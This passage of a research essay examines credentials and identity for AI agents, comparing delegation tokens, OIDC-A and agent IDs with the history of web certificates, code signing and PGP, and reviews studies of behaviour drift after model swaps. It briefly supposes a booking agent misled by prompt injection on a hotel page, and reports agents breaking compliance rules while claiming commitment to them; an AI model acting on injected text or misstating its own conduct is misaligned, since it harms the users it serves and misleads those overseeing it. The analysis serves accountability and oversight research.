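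- The user's ID token describes the person. The login service, called an OpenID provider, signs it.
- The Agent-ID token describes the agent. It may hold just an identifier, or add documentation, capabilities and known limitations. The user registers the agent with the provider, perhaps automatically through a vendor.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with limits and an expiry date.

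Lampson and colleagues described a similar construction, "$B$ for $A$", for a principal $B$ that acts on $A$'s behalf. It takes effect only after $A$ delegates and $B$ accepts, because both are responsible for the statements that follow. They made these delegations expire after about 30 minutes so that $A$ could end one by not renewing it.

South and colleagues discuss a flight purchase much like Friday's. A user could give an agent a credit card number and tell it in the prompt to stay within budget, but then keeping to the budget depends on the model's reliability. They would rather have the booking service enforce an explicit spending limit. If the customer had signed a delegation token with a limit of 800 euros, the airline could have refused the order whichever model proposed it, because neither the limit nor the check depends on the agent's configuration.

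A spending limit works only if the airline enforces it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that records of delegation support a decision, but services have to enforce the limits, which must be precise enough for ordinary software to apply. South and colleagues consider natural-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone, and suggest that a model translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. Even then, a price limit doesn't check the destination, so it won't stop an agent from spending 790 euros on a flight to the wrong Valencia.

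The hashes could let the customer approve or refuse a change of model. Suppose the Agent-ID token names model M1. If the company issues a new token that names M2, the token's hash changes and the customer's delegation no longer matches it. The customer would have to sign again, which might be reasonable for a large purchase but would be tiresome for every software update. However, the design does not require the token to name a model, and if the company keeps using the old token after switching models, the delegation still matches.

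In another of South and colleagues' examples, an agent that can only read text works in a medical portal that also holds video recordings. If the agent's credential declared this limitation, the portal could request that a person review the videos. But if an operator replaced a model that could process video with one that could not, and left the old credential in place, nothing in the credential would prompt that request.

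### A field for the model

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a token signed by an authorization server, the service that issues tokens in OAuth. The token must include the agent's type, model and provider, an identifier for the running instance, and the party that most recently delegated authority to it. The model's version, the agent's capabilities and attestation evidence are recommended, but there is no field for the system prompt. If one agent passes work to another, the token can include the chain of delegations, and the recipient must check that no step grants more authority than the one before it.

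OIDC-A makes a good test for a broad claim by Otsuka and colleagues. They divide the identity of AI systems into four kinds:

- Model identity belongs to the trained weights, the architecture and the training history.
- Agent identity belongs to a configured deployment, with its prompt, persona and tools.
- Workload identity belongs to a particular running process.
- Delegated identity is authority that comes from a person or organisation, and any of the other kinds can carry it.

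They warn that people who confuse these end up solving the wrong problem. At the travel company, for example, Thursday's swap changed the agent's model identity and its agent identity, but it could have left the process and the customer's permission unchanged. A SPIFFE credential and a delegation token would then both have been correct on Friday without revealing the change.

Otsuka and colleagues also argue that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content, by which they mean the weights, the prompt and the intent behind the agent's next action. Even under OIDC-A, which requires a token to name the model, that name can be wrong. If the authorization server issued a token on Friday that named M1, the token would be false.

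Under OIDC-A, whoever registers an agent supplies a list of the models it supports, and the server may copy the model name from that list. If it does, its signature adds no evidence that the name is correct. The airline can conclude that the server named M2 as the model, but not that M2 is running. The recommended attestation evidence might give the airline a better reason to believe this, if the evidence covers the model, but a token can conform to OIDC-A without any.

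The model name is also imprecise. Nagabhushanaradhya gives the example "gpt-4", a general name that can cover several versions, and a fine-tuned model might keep its old name. Nagabhushanaradhya expects the provider field to establish accountability by identifying the organisation responsible, but defines a provider as one that creates, trains, deploys or hosts the agent. For Friday's order, that could be the travel company or the supplier of M2, and the dispute is partly about which of them is to blame.

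The claim about containers holds against OIDC-A, with some qualification. A credential can describe the content, but the signature authenticates only the source of the description. SPIRE's image selector is a partial exception because the issuer checks some of the content, although it doesn't pass the result on. Otsuka and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. Elsewhere in the same work, they write that an agent's credential proves what model is running, which a name in a token cannot do.

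They also group intent with weights and prompts, but it belongs in a separate category. An operator can, at least in principle, record an agent's weights and prompt, and someone could check that record, but no credential issued in advance could state what the agent will intend later. Better engineering might give relying parties reliable information about the agent's configuration and still leave them unable to predict its next order.

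### An identifier for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying instances, which are smaller units than agents. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. If a malicious hotel page misled the travel agent while it was serving one customer, an instance identifier would help investigators separate that booking from the thousands of others the agent handled that day.

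In Chan and colleagues' framework, an ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. They suggest the format `system_identifier:instance_identifier` for the identifier. All of Friday's sessions with the travel agent would share the first half, and each would have its own second half. Attributes can be almost anything useful to the other party. Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The system prompt and external memory are also possible attributes. Since a prompt may contain private information, a deployer could reveal only what is relevant, such as whether it includes a jailbreak (text meant to defeat the model's safeguards).

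They list four conditions that a party needs before it can trust that an ID gives accurate information about an instance:

1. The ID that the party received is the one that its author created.
2. The claimed author is the real author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance in question.
4. The party trusts the author.

The first three conditions guard against someone altering the ID in transit, forging one in the author's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different system. Chan and colleagues call an ID verifiable if it withstands all three attacks, and they suggest existing tools to achieve this: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and standards that bind a record of origin to a piece of content. They set aside the fourth condition as a complex social question. They also leave the accuracy of the attributes out of scope, since even a trusted author can make a mistake. They give the example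 of OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the first release.

These are reasonable limits for a first proposal, but they mostly exclude a model swap. In the third attack, an outsider takes a genuine ID and uses it for another system. A travel company that replaces M1 and keeps the old ID does much the same thing, except that the company also wrote the ID. No signature can protect a relying party from that, because the company can sign whatever it needs to. Chan and colleagues think the system identifier should change with the model, but the deployer has to make the change. They suggest regular audits to catch inaccurate attributes, and they say investigators should probably not treat IDs as the sole or conclusive evidence about an incident.

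### Which swaps leave a credential valid

After any of the swaps below, every credential in the table would still verify until it expired or the issuer revoked it, because later events don't affect a signature. The table shows whether the credential's contents would still be true. "True" means that the swap makes nothing in the credential wrong, and "false" means that it makes something wrong. "False if listed" applies where the issuer or operator chooses whether to include the affected information. The last column assumes that the operator hands the agent and its key to another company.

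| Credential | New weights | New fine-tune | New prompt | New tools | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key or DID | True | True | True | True | True |
| Certificate in the operator's name | True | True | True | True | False |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE credential | True | True | True | True | False |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | True | True | True | False if the listed skills change | False |
| Delegation token with Agent-ID token | False if listed | False if listed | False if listed | False if listed | False if listed |
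| OIDC-A token | False if the model's name changes | False if the model's name changes | True | False if listed | False if the provider field names the old operator |
| System-plus-instance ID | False | False | False if listed | False if listed | False if listed |

The bare key does best only because it contains no claim that a swap could make false. A credential with claims that can become false gives the relying party more information, and it gives a court something definite to ask the operator about. The prompt column is the weakest by that measure, because none of these schemes requires a credential to include anything about the prompt. If the line about direct flights added on Thursday caused the overspend, the travel company could have presented any of these credentials on Friday without making a false statement about the agent's instructions.

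## How web certificates and PGP keys came to be trusted too far

A credential can mislead people even if everything in it is true. If the airline accepts Friday's order because the travel company's certificate is valid, it may assume that someone has checked the agent's behaviour, when the issuer checked only the company's name. Trust is misplaced when a relying party acts on more than its evidence supports. Web certificates, signed software and PGP offer about three decades of examples, and the mistakes take three forms:

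- Overreading: the binding is true, but the relying party takes it to mean more than it does.
- False binding: the issuer has tied the key to the wrong party.
- Harmful content: the key really does belong to the party named, but the thing it signed does damage.

False bindings and overreading need different remedies. Stricter checks by issuers can prevent false bindings, but they don't stop people from reading too much into a credential, and they may encourage it by making the credential look more impressive.

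### The padlock

Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, complained that vendors had oversold certificates as an answer to security problems. As they described the sales pitch, a certificate gives you the keyholder's name, so you know who the keyholder is, and that is what you needed to know. They thought each of these inferences was weak. The John Robinson in the certificate may not be the one you know. Even if he is, an issuer that checked his name has not checked whether he is authorized to sign a million-dollar purchase order.

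The web's most common certificates, called domain-validated certificates, only require an applicant to show that it controls a web address, so they don't establish a person's or company's name. Before Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began giving these certificates away, people asked how it would keep them from criminals. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) replied on its behalf that such a certificate ties a public key to a domain and contains no information about the site's content or who runs it. Issuers cannot watch what sites publish, and a site can change much faster than an issuer can grant or revoke certificates. An attacker refused by one issuer can also try another. Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019, mainly because many people expected it to.

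Criminals obtained free certificates for phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites* reported a 2017 estimate, extrapolated from a sample of 1,000 domains, that 96.7 per cent of the Let's Encrypt certificates containing the word "PayPal" belonged to phishing sites. By early 2021, about 83 per cent of phishing sites used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that a certificate makes possible, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021*. Of the certificates on those sites, 94.5 per cent were domain-validated. These certificates could all be accurate, because the phishers did control the domains.

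Browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Only 11 per cent said just that the connection was secure, which is the correct answer. Another 59 per cent expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30 per cent expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. When shown a mock-up of an unfamiliar shop with a padlock in the address bar, 74 per cent said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50 per cent when the researchers removed the padlock. People may notice a padlock more in a survey about trust than they do when shopping, so the real effect could be smaller.

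Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol in September 2023. Google's security team, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*, said it made the change because users misunderstood the icon and nearly all phishing sites had it too. By then, more than 95 per cent of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so the padlock appeared on almost every page and could not help users tell honest sites from dishonest ones.

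The finer details of a certificate don't reliably distinguish phishing sites from honest ones either. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) compared 762 Danish phishing domains with 1,260 popular sites and 2,000 little-visited ones. The phishing domains differed from the popular sites in several ways, but often resembled the little-visited ones, and no single feature reliably identified them. A rule that distrusted short-lived or free certificates would therefore harm many small, honest businesses. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), Let's Encrypt's certificates appeared in 68 per cent of scans of phishing sites outside free hosting services, but also in 38.3 per cent of scans of benign sites.

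### "Stripe, Inc" and the green bar

Extended-validation (EV) certificates were one attempt to provide the guarantee of identity that people read into the padlock. The issuer checks that a legal entity stands behind the domain, which can take days or weeks and costs more. Browsers used to display the entity's name beside the address, often in green.

In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll paid $100 for the incorporation and $77 for an EV certificate (Willison, *12th December 2017*, 2017). Safari then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address. The process took less than an hour of Carroll's time, according to an account quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018).

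The binding was true, since Carroll's company really was called Stripe, Inc. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) explains that Comodo, the issuer, revoked the certificate some months later under a rule against "misleading" certificates. When another issuer certified the same Kentucky company, Hardeman (2018) protested on a Mozilla mailing list, and Ryan Sleevi replied that the certificate complied fully with the EV guidelines. Both positions are defensible, because a legal name is unique only within a register and the people who saw the green bar did not know which register it referred to.

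Few users would probably have looked at the company name that browsers showed for sites with extended validation (EV) certificates. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment from January 2019 in which Chrome hid the name from 1 per cent of its users and continued to show it to another 1 per cent. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, they should have been more cautious without it, for example by leaving sooner or not entering their card details, but they were not. Users in both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 visits to EV pages, and the differences in time spent, downloads and automatic filling of card details were all small enough to be due to chance. Among the 20 most-visited EV sites, only one had a drop in visits that was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

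The experiment removed the name from genuine sites, so it couldn't show whether a missing name would have alarmed someone at an odd web address. A survey of 1,242 people in the United States and Britain tested something closer to Carroll's trick. Participants saw a PayPal or HSBC login page, and some saw the wrong country code beside the company's name, such as Russia's or Mexico's. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable they felt about logging in. At most 8 per cent of any American group and 5 per cent of any British group mentioned the code, and one person who noticed Mexico's code on a PayPal page thought it seemed legitimate.

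Safari had already stopped showing the company name when Hunt declared extended validation (EV) finished in *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead* in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in the autumn of 2019. APWG's figures for 2021 suggest that the issuers' checks did keep criminals out, since only 11 phishing sites had EV certificates and all 11 were hacked legitimate sites. But phishers had little need for EV certificates if their victims didn't notice when one was missing.

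People could make a similar mistake with agents by treating a verified identity as a sign of good conduct. An online marketplace might put a "verified agent" badge on the travel company's listing after checking its name and key. Customers could easily think the marketplace had also tested whether the agent stays within budget. The badge would also remain after Thursday's swap.

The comparison with the padlock is weaker where software, rather than a person, checks the credential. The airline's server applies whatever rule its engineers wrote, so if one engineer reads too much into the credential, the mistake can affect every order. This has already happened with signed programs. In 2017, Microsoft's SmartScreen, which warns Windows users about suspicious downloads, gave publishers with EV certificates a good reputation immediately, while others had to earn theirs. A mistaken rule is at least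 easier to correct than the habits of a billion web users.

### Certificates for the wrong party

In January 2001, someone claiming to work for Microsoft persuaded VeriSign, then the leading certificate issuer, to provide two certificates for signing software under the name "Microsoft Corporation". *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signed malicious software by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, attributes the mistake to human error in VeriSign's identity check. Even someone who read the certificates correctly would have been deceived, because they falsely identified their holder as Microsoft.

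An issuer can also lose control of its own systems. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for any address ending in google.com. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in by July but did not warn browser makers or the public. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers Google used, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

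Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. But browsers let every issuer on their lists vouch for any name on the web, or "speak for" it in the logic of Lampson and colleagues, so google.com was only as secure as the most careless issuer. Public logs now partly remedy this by letting a domain's owner look for certificates it never requested.

Software certificates have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found 27 that issuers had granted to malware authors after inadequate checks. In 22 cases, the applicant had apparently impersonated a real business, such as a Korean delivery company that had no reason to publish software and so was unlikely to notice. The other five seem to have involved shell companies. These are harder to classify because, if the shell company legally exists, the name in the certificate may be correct but still conceal who is behind it.

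Attackers still look for the weakest issuer. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes applicants who choose issuers in countries with lax identity checks. Others obtain several certificates under slightly altered versions of one name, and the study found 3,484 groups of these near-duplicates.

An impostor could similarly get an issuer to bind the impostor's key to the travel company's name. A customer who followed the operator argument would then blame a company that had nothing to do with the order. Much of what web issuers have learned should help here, since checking a company's name is the same task whether its key will sign web pages or plane tickets.

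It helps less when a credential names the wrong model. Google had both the means and the motive to discover DigiNotar's false certificates. If the travel company's credential wrongly named M1 on Friday, the supplier would know which model the company was calling but would probably never see the credential, while the airline would see the credential but not the calls. A binding to a model can also become false without any fraud or carelessness by the issuer, simply because the model is swapped.

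### Genuine signatures on harmful software

Windows checks signatures on programs so that users can see who published them and whether anyone has altered them since. To learn how malware passes this check, Kim and colleagues assembled 153,853 signed files from Symantec's antivirus records and other sources. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and very few of those called it adware. They found 189 malicious programs with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

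To work out how the attackers had obtained the keys, the researchers looked at what else each certificate had signed. An impostor has no reason to sign harmless programs, so if a certificate had signed both harmless and malicious ones, its rightful owner was probably sharing the key with a thief without knowing it. Using this test and some manual investigation, they concluded that 72 of the 111 certificates had stolen keys. One belonged to the Taiwanese chip maker Realtek, and its key had signed part of Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010. Eight of the publishers they contacted replied, and five had not known about the problem. One said that all its developers had access to the machines where it kept its keys.

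The owners of three other certificates had signed malware themselves, with no theft involved. A program called Induc infected the computers of people who wrote software in the Delphi language. It inserted itself into the files that the compiler uses, so the next program they compiled contained a copy, which they then signed and distributed. Kim and colleagues counted 180 infected developer machines among about 93,000 infected computers. The signatures named the right publishers, who had meant to sign the programs but didn't know they contained malware.

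Some publishers knowingly sign harmful software. Adware makers, for example, usually have legitimate certificates in their own names. Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million malicious files with some kind of signature, and about 1.9 million of them were adware and similar unwanted programs. Their collection is far larger than the one from 2017 but provides less information about causes. They could determine whether someone had stolen the key, borrowed an identity or invented one for only 602 of the 23,252 abused certificates from publicly trusted issuers.

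Friday's order falls into this third category, assuming nobody had stolen K. If prompt injection on a hotel's web page had misled the agent, Induc would be the closest precedent, because the owner's own system would have signed something an outsider had influenced.

But a software publisher signs the program itself. Anyone with a copy can scan it or run it in isolation, and if one antivirus company identifies it as malware, others can recognise the same file by its digest. The travel company signs only the order and keeps the program that produced it. Scanning the order wouldn't show whether it was malicious, because the same 1,150-euro ticket would be fine for a customer with a limit of 1,200. Stronger protection for keys, which issuers began to demand after 2016, would have stopped many of the thefts that Kim and colleagues found, but it would not stop an agent from making bad purchases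 with its owner's key.

### Valid keys and trusted owners in PGP

PGP's designers saw the danger of reading too much into a key, so the software distinguishes validity from trust. Validity is the user's confidence that a key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is the user's confidence that the key's owner checks other people's keys carefully before signing them. The user sets the level of trust for each owner, and rules such as GnuPG's then determine which keys count as valid.

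Alice can be sure that a key belongs to Bob without trusting his signatures on other people's keys. She may have received his key from him in person, but also know that he signs any key he is sent. She can then set his trust to "none", and her software will accept his messages but ignore his signatures on strangers' keys. This setting is private. If Alice signs Bob's key, that signature is usually public, so Carol can see that Alice vouched for the key but not what Alice thinks of Bob's judgement.

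Even full trust in PGP covers only how well someone checks who owns a key before signing it. Bob might check passports meticulously and still be someone who never repays a loan. If several airlines signed the travel company's key, K, their signatures would help another airline decide whether K belonged to the company. The airlines would not be recommending the company's agent, though a newcomer who saw all their signatures might well think they were.

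The web of trust also reached few people. In 2011 Alexander Ulrich and colleagues published an analysis of about 2.7 million keys from the public key servers. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had only about 45,000 members, less than 2 per cent of the total. Even inside this group, a chain was useful only if the user trusted every signer along it. Most strangers who exchanged PGP keys therefore had no chain between them, and had to check a key some other way or hope it was right.

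Software developers still kept signing their code. The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download Python code, let developers upload a PGP signature with each file. In May 2023 the security engineer William Woodruff audited about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years, made with 1,069 keys. About 30 per cent of the keys were missing from the main public key servers, and nearly half of the rest were unusable for other reasons, such as having expired. Only the remaining 36 per cent could be used to verify a signature, and even those came with no evidence that the key's owner was the right person to publish the package. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures within days.

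A signature that nobody verifies can be worse than none, because it may still reassure people. Kim and colleagues copied old signatures from legitimate programs onto five ransomware samples. The signatures did not match the files, so any proper check would have rejected them. Yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the unsigned ransomware missed at least one sample after a signature was added, probably because they gave signed files less scrutiny.

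Agents could repeat PyPI's experience if many operators publish signed cards and identifiers but few relying parties verify them. Automation would help, since software can fetch keys and follow chains, which PGP users found tiring to do themselves. But it can only automate the calculation of validity. Someone still has to decide whose claims about an agent to trust, and on which subjects, just as Alice had to decide how far to trust Bob in PGP.

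### What protects people when a website changes

The owner of a website can replace every page without changing its certificate, much as the travel company replaced M1 without changing K. People use such sites every day, mostly without harm. Certificates are only part of the reason, because other safeguards deal with the content.

Aas pointed out that Google and Microsoft, which make browsers, scan the content of web pages on a vast scale for phishing and malware, and can flag a single bad page on an otherwise innocent site. When a user is about to open a flagged page, the browser can cover the screen with a warning. Thompson and colleagues considered such warnings more promising than padlocks and green bars, because users have to deal with a warning but can fail to notice a missing symbol. Browsers also restrict what a page can do to the visitor's computer, whoever published it.

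Ellison and Schneier observed in 2000 that online commerce was already flourishing although hardly any customers had certificates, and they gave PKI no credit for this. They contrasted PKI with credit cards, whose rules protect customers after a mistake. A customer could object to a charge from a telephone or mail order, and the merchant then had to prove that the customer had made it. Some early digital signature laws instead held the owner of a certified key responsible for anything signed with it, even by a virus.

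How well these protections would work for agents depends mostly on what they need to observe. A crawler can usually fetch the same web page that a visitor sees. But the airline never sees the travel company's prompt or model, and the company's orders are private, so an outside filter has little to inspect. Someone could send the agent test bookings, but a dishonest operator might recognise them and switch to a better-behaved configuration to handle them, as some phishing sites show harmless pages to suspected crawlers. The filter would also have to detect Thursday's edit quickly, since the agent might place hundreds of orders before the next test.

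Protections that don't depend on the agent's inner workings carry over more easily. A card company can reverse a payment no matter which model placed the order. The signed spending limit in a delegation token is another example, and the airline could ask the customer to confirm any fare over a certain amount.

Buying a ticket is an easy case, however, because the limit is a number and the airline can cancel the sale. If an employer uses an agent to screen job applications, there is no price to check against a limit, and a rejected applicant may never find out that anything went wrong. An applicant cannot tell from a decision letter that the employer has changed the model. Neither a refund nor a warning screen would help, so someone would need evidence about the agent's configuration.

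## Whether a changed agent is still the same agent

Suppose an employer replaces the model behind its screening agent in May, then tells a rejected applicant in June that the same agent assessed every candidate this year. This is true if the applicant wants to know whom to complain to, because one employer ran the agent throughout. But April's candidates may not have faced the same standard, and if that is what the applicant wants to know, the statement could be false. The agent kept the same key and name all year, so neither can show whether the standard changed.

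### Sameness for a purpose

Whether two agents are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Let $f_p(A)$ be the facts about agent $A$ that matter for purpose $p$. Then $A$ and $B$ are the same for that purpose if $f_p(A) = f_p(B)$.

For billing, the only fact that matters may be which account pays. For blame, it is which party must answer for what the agent does. For prediction, it is how likely the agent is to take each possible action in situations the relying party cares about. After Thursday's swap, the travel company's agent was the same agent for billing and, at least under the operator argument, for blame, but it may have been a different agent for prediction.

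The answers also vary with the kind of change. Suppose the travel company had replaced M1 with M2 and kept the old prompt, P1. The customer would still pay the same firm and complain to it. If M2 came from a new supplier, the company could hold that supplier to account. Nobody would know how well M2 followed P1 until someone tried it.

If the company had instead kept M1 and rewritten the prompt, no supplier would have been involved in the change, so the company would find it harder to blame anyone else. The new prompt could still matter more than new weights would for predicting the agent's behavior.

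In the holiday season the company might run a thousand copies of one configuration. An airline that offers one discount per customer should count them as one customer. The copies also start out the same, so anyone predicting their behavior can test one and apply the result to the rest, and they share any flaw. But an investigator still needs to know which copy placed Friday's order.

Many small edits over a year raise a different problem. Relying parties will usually accept a slight change in behaviour. Let $q_A$ be the probability that agent $A$ exceeds a customer's limit, and suppose the airline treats two versions as the same if

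$$|q_A - q_B| \le \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ set at 1 percentage point. If the company edits the prompt every month and each edit adds 0.4 points, every version passes when the airline compares it with the one before. After twelve edits the probability has risen by 4.8 points. Exact equality carries over from one step to the next, but "close enough" does not. The company can avoid this by comparing every version with January's, provided it can still run January's. If the supplier has retired the old model, it can't.

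### Where rival criteria draw the line

Chan and colleagues identify a system mainly by its model. Under their scheme, ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 would have different system identifiers. A fine-tuned model would also get a new identifier, linked to the original's, because fine-tuning can change behaviour. But a company could rewrite the system prompt completely and keep the same identifier.

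If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets a new ID linked to the original conversation, because an earlier incident may help predict what either branch will do. For a similar reason, Chan and colleagues tentatively let a saved session keep its ID when someone reloads it.

Zhao and Zhao (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. In their architecture, RIPA, the lasting agent consists of an identity record (including its name, relationships and values), its memory, and its "body" (its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies). The model, the general-purpose framework that runs it, and the server are all replaceable. An agent that moves to a new model is still the same agent if its identity record and body are unchanged, its new memory continues the old one, and the people in charge of the agent authorised the move. It also remains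 the same agent after an authorised prompt edit, which creates a new revision of its body.

RIPA needs the condition about authority because agents can be copied. If someone copies an agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same name and memories, and either could claim to be the original. During a RIPA migration, the old copy therefore stops accepting work and loses its authority before the new one starts. Without a policy for running several copies at once, only one may carry on as the agent. This would stop two copies of the travel agent from finishing the same booking, but it depends on trustworthy operators and cooperating software. Zhao and Zhao exclude rogue copies with working credentials. If a thief copied the agent along with K, the airline would accept orders from both copies.

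Zhao and Zhao tested the design on a working agent, moving it between two computers and then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. Its identity record, the revision of its body and 22 past task numbers survived. In another test, five supervised round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, succeeded on the first attempt, though the tasks were simple arithmetic. They claim only that the records and unfinished work carried over, not that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

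Under a stricter criterion, any change to the hash of the whole configuration would mean a new agent. This requires no judgement about which changes matter, and two parties with the same record will always agree. However, correcting a spelling mistake would create a new agent, just as replacing the model would.

| Change | Chan and colleagues | RIPA | Strict hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, old prompt | New system identifier | Same agent, if authorised | New agent |
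| New prompt, old weights | Same system identifier | Same agent with a new revision, if authorised | New agent |
| A thousand copies | One system identifier, a thousand instance identifiers | Shared history, but only one may continue as the agent unless a policy allows more | One agent |
| Many small edits | Same system identifier, unless an edit changes the model | Same agent with many revisions, if authorised | A new agent after every edit |

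For Thursday's swap, Chan and colleagues' scheme would record the move to M2, and RIPA would record the edited prompt as a change to the agent's body. The new system identifier is the better clue if M2 misread the limit, and the new revision number is the better clue if the line about direct flights caused the overspend. The strict hash would register both changes but wouldn't show which one caused the overspend.

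The two criteria suit different purposes, and neither is wrong about what an agent is. Chan and colleagues want to help people decide whether to deal with a system and investigate it after an incident, while Zhao and Zhao want an operator to be able to move an agent without losing its work or creating a rival. But using either criterion to predict behaviour requires an empirical assumption about whether behaviour depends more on the weights or on the prompt and memory.

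### One persona on three models

Operators who replace a model typically load the old persona, memory and rules onto the new one and expect the agent to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this expectation. They describe an agent as

$$A = (M, \Sigma, P)$$

where $M$ is the model, $\Sigma$ is the persona and memory that the operator supplies, and $P$ is the task and its format. They changed $M$ and kept the rest fixed. An agent had drifted, in their terms, if its behaviour changed by more than it did when they ran the same model twice.

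They used three models with openly available weights: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The persona was an office assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and the memory described three occasions when the assistant had refused to cut corners. The 96 test items came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance, and covered 12 regulated domains, with four kinds of pressure (one of them no pressure at all) and two forms of instruction. Each run had three steps:

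1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They gave it a scenario with several options, only some of which followed the rules.
3. They challenged its choice and recorded whether its final decision complied.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers. The researchers ran each item five times in each of four conditions: with the persona and memory, with the same material in a fresh session, without that material, and with an extra paragraph. The extra paragraph stated that the agent's backend had changed but its identity had not, and instructed the agent to act on its established principles. With three models and 96 items, this made 5,760 runs.

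| Model | Compliance with persona and memory | Effect of adding them | Average stated commitment, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.2 points | 4.90 |
| Gemma | 97.1% | +5.8 points | 4.98 |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +1.2 points | 4.94 |

Two of the three pairs differed significantly. Gemma complied more often than GLM by 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2) and more often than DeepSeek by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was not significant, and neither was any difference between two runs of the same model. An operator that moved from Gemma to GLM would see the share of rule-breaking decisions more than double, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent.

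The agents' stated commitment to the rules did not reveal this. It scored 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, with or without the persona. An operator that checked a new model by asking whether it would follow policy would have approved all three. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have distinguished the models, but they did not try one.

The persona had a significant effect only on Gemma, which went from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant when the persona was added. This is a problem for using RIPA's boundary to predict behaviour, because the same persona and memory can affect one model a great deal and another hardly at all. It is also a problem for a system identifier that ignores the prompt, because adding the persona to Gemma changed its compliance by 5.8 points, more than any change of model did.

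These results cover only three models, one benchmark and one persona. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which may hide differences in how agents approach a task. The scoring model might have favoured some models' answers. It also could not classify 80 runs, 60 of them from GLM, and the researchers excluded those from the compliance rates. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. The interval for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek barely excludes zero, so a correction would probably make that difference non-significant.

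The conclusion that GLM and DeepSeek preserve an agent's identity is even weaker. The interval for the difference between them runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the true difference could be as large as the one counted as drift between GLM and Gemma. Two models with the same average could also break different rules, and an operator that handles medical records would care which ones. The study provides better evidence that swapping models can change behaviour than that any particular swap is safe.

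### A persona that stopped loading

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Nobody had replaced the model or edited the persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the fault to the surrounding software, which included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, although the agent could still read the whole conversation.

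Fraile Navarro then ran the same model with and without the fault. Each session had 1 to 15 automated check-ins, which prompt an agent to see whether it has anything to do, followed by a message from a human. None of the 20 sessions went wrong when the software supplied the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 did when it supplied the persona only on the first turn. In many of the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party or failed to recognise that its user was talking to it.

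After losing the persona text, the agent still spoke as Paul in all 20 sessions that began with a friendly human conversation instead of the check-ins. An agent could also seem to recover when it had not. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona throughout. These counts use a scoring scheme revised after the scorers disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The experiments covered one model family and one set of software, so other agents may lose the persona more or less easily.

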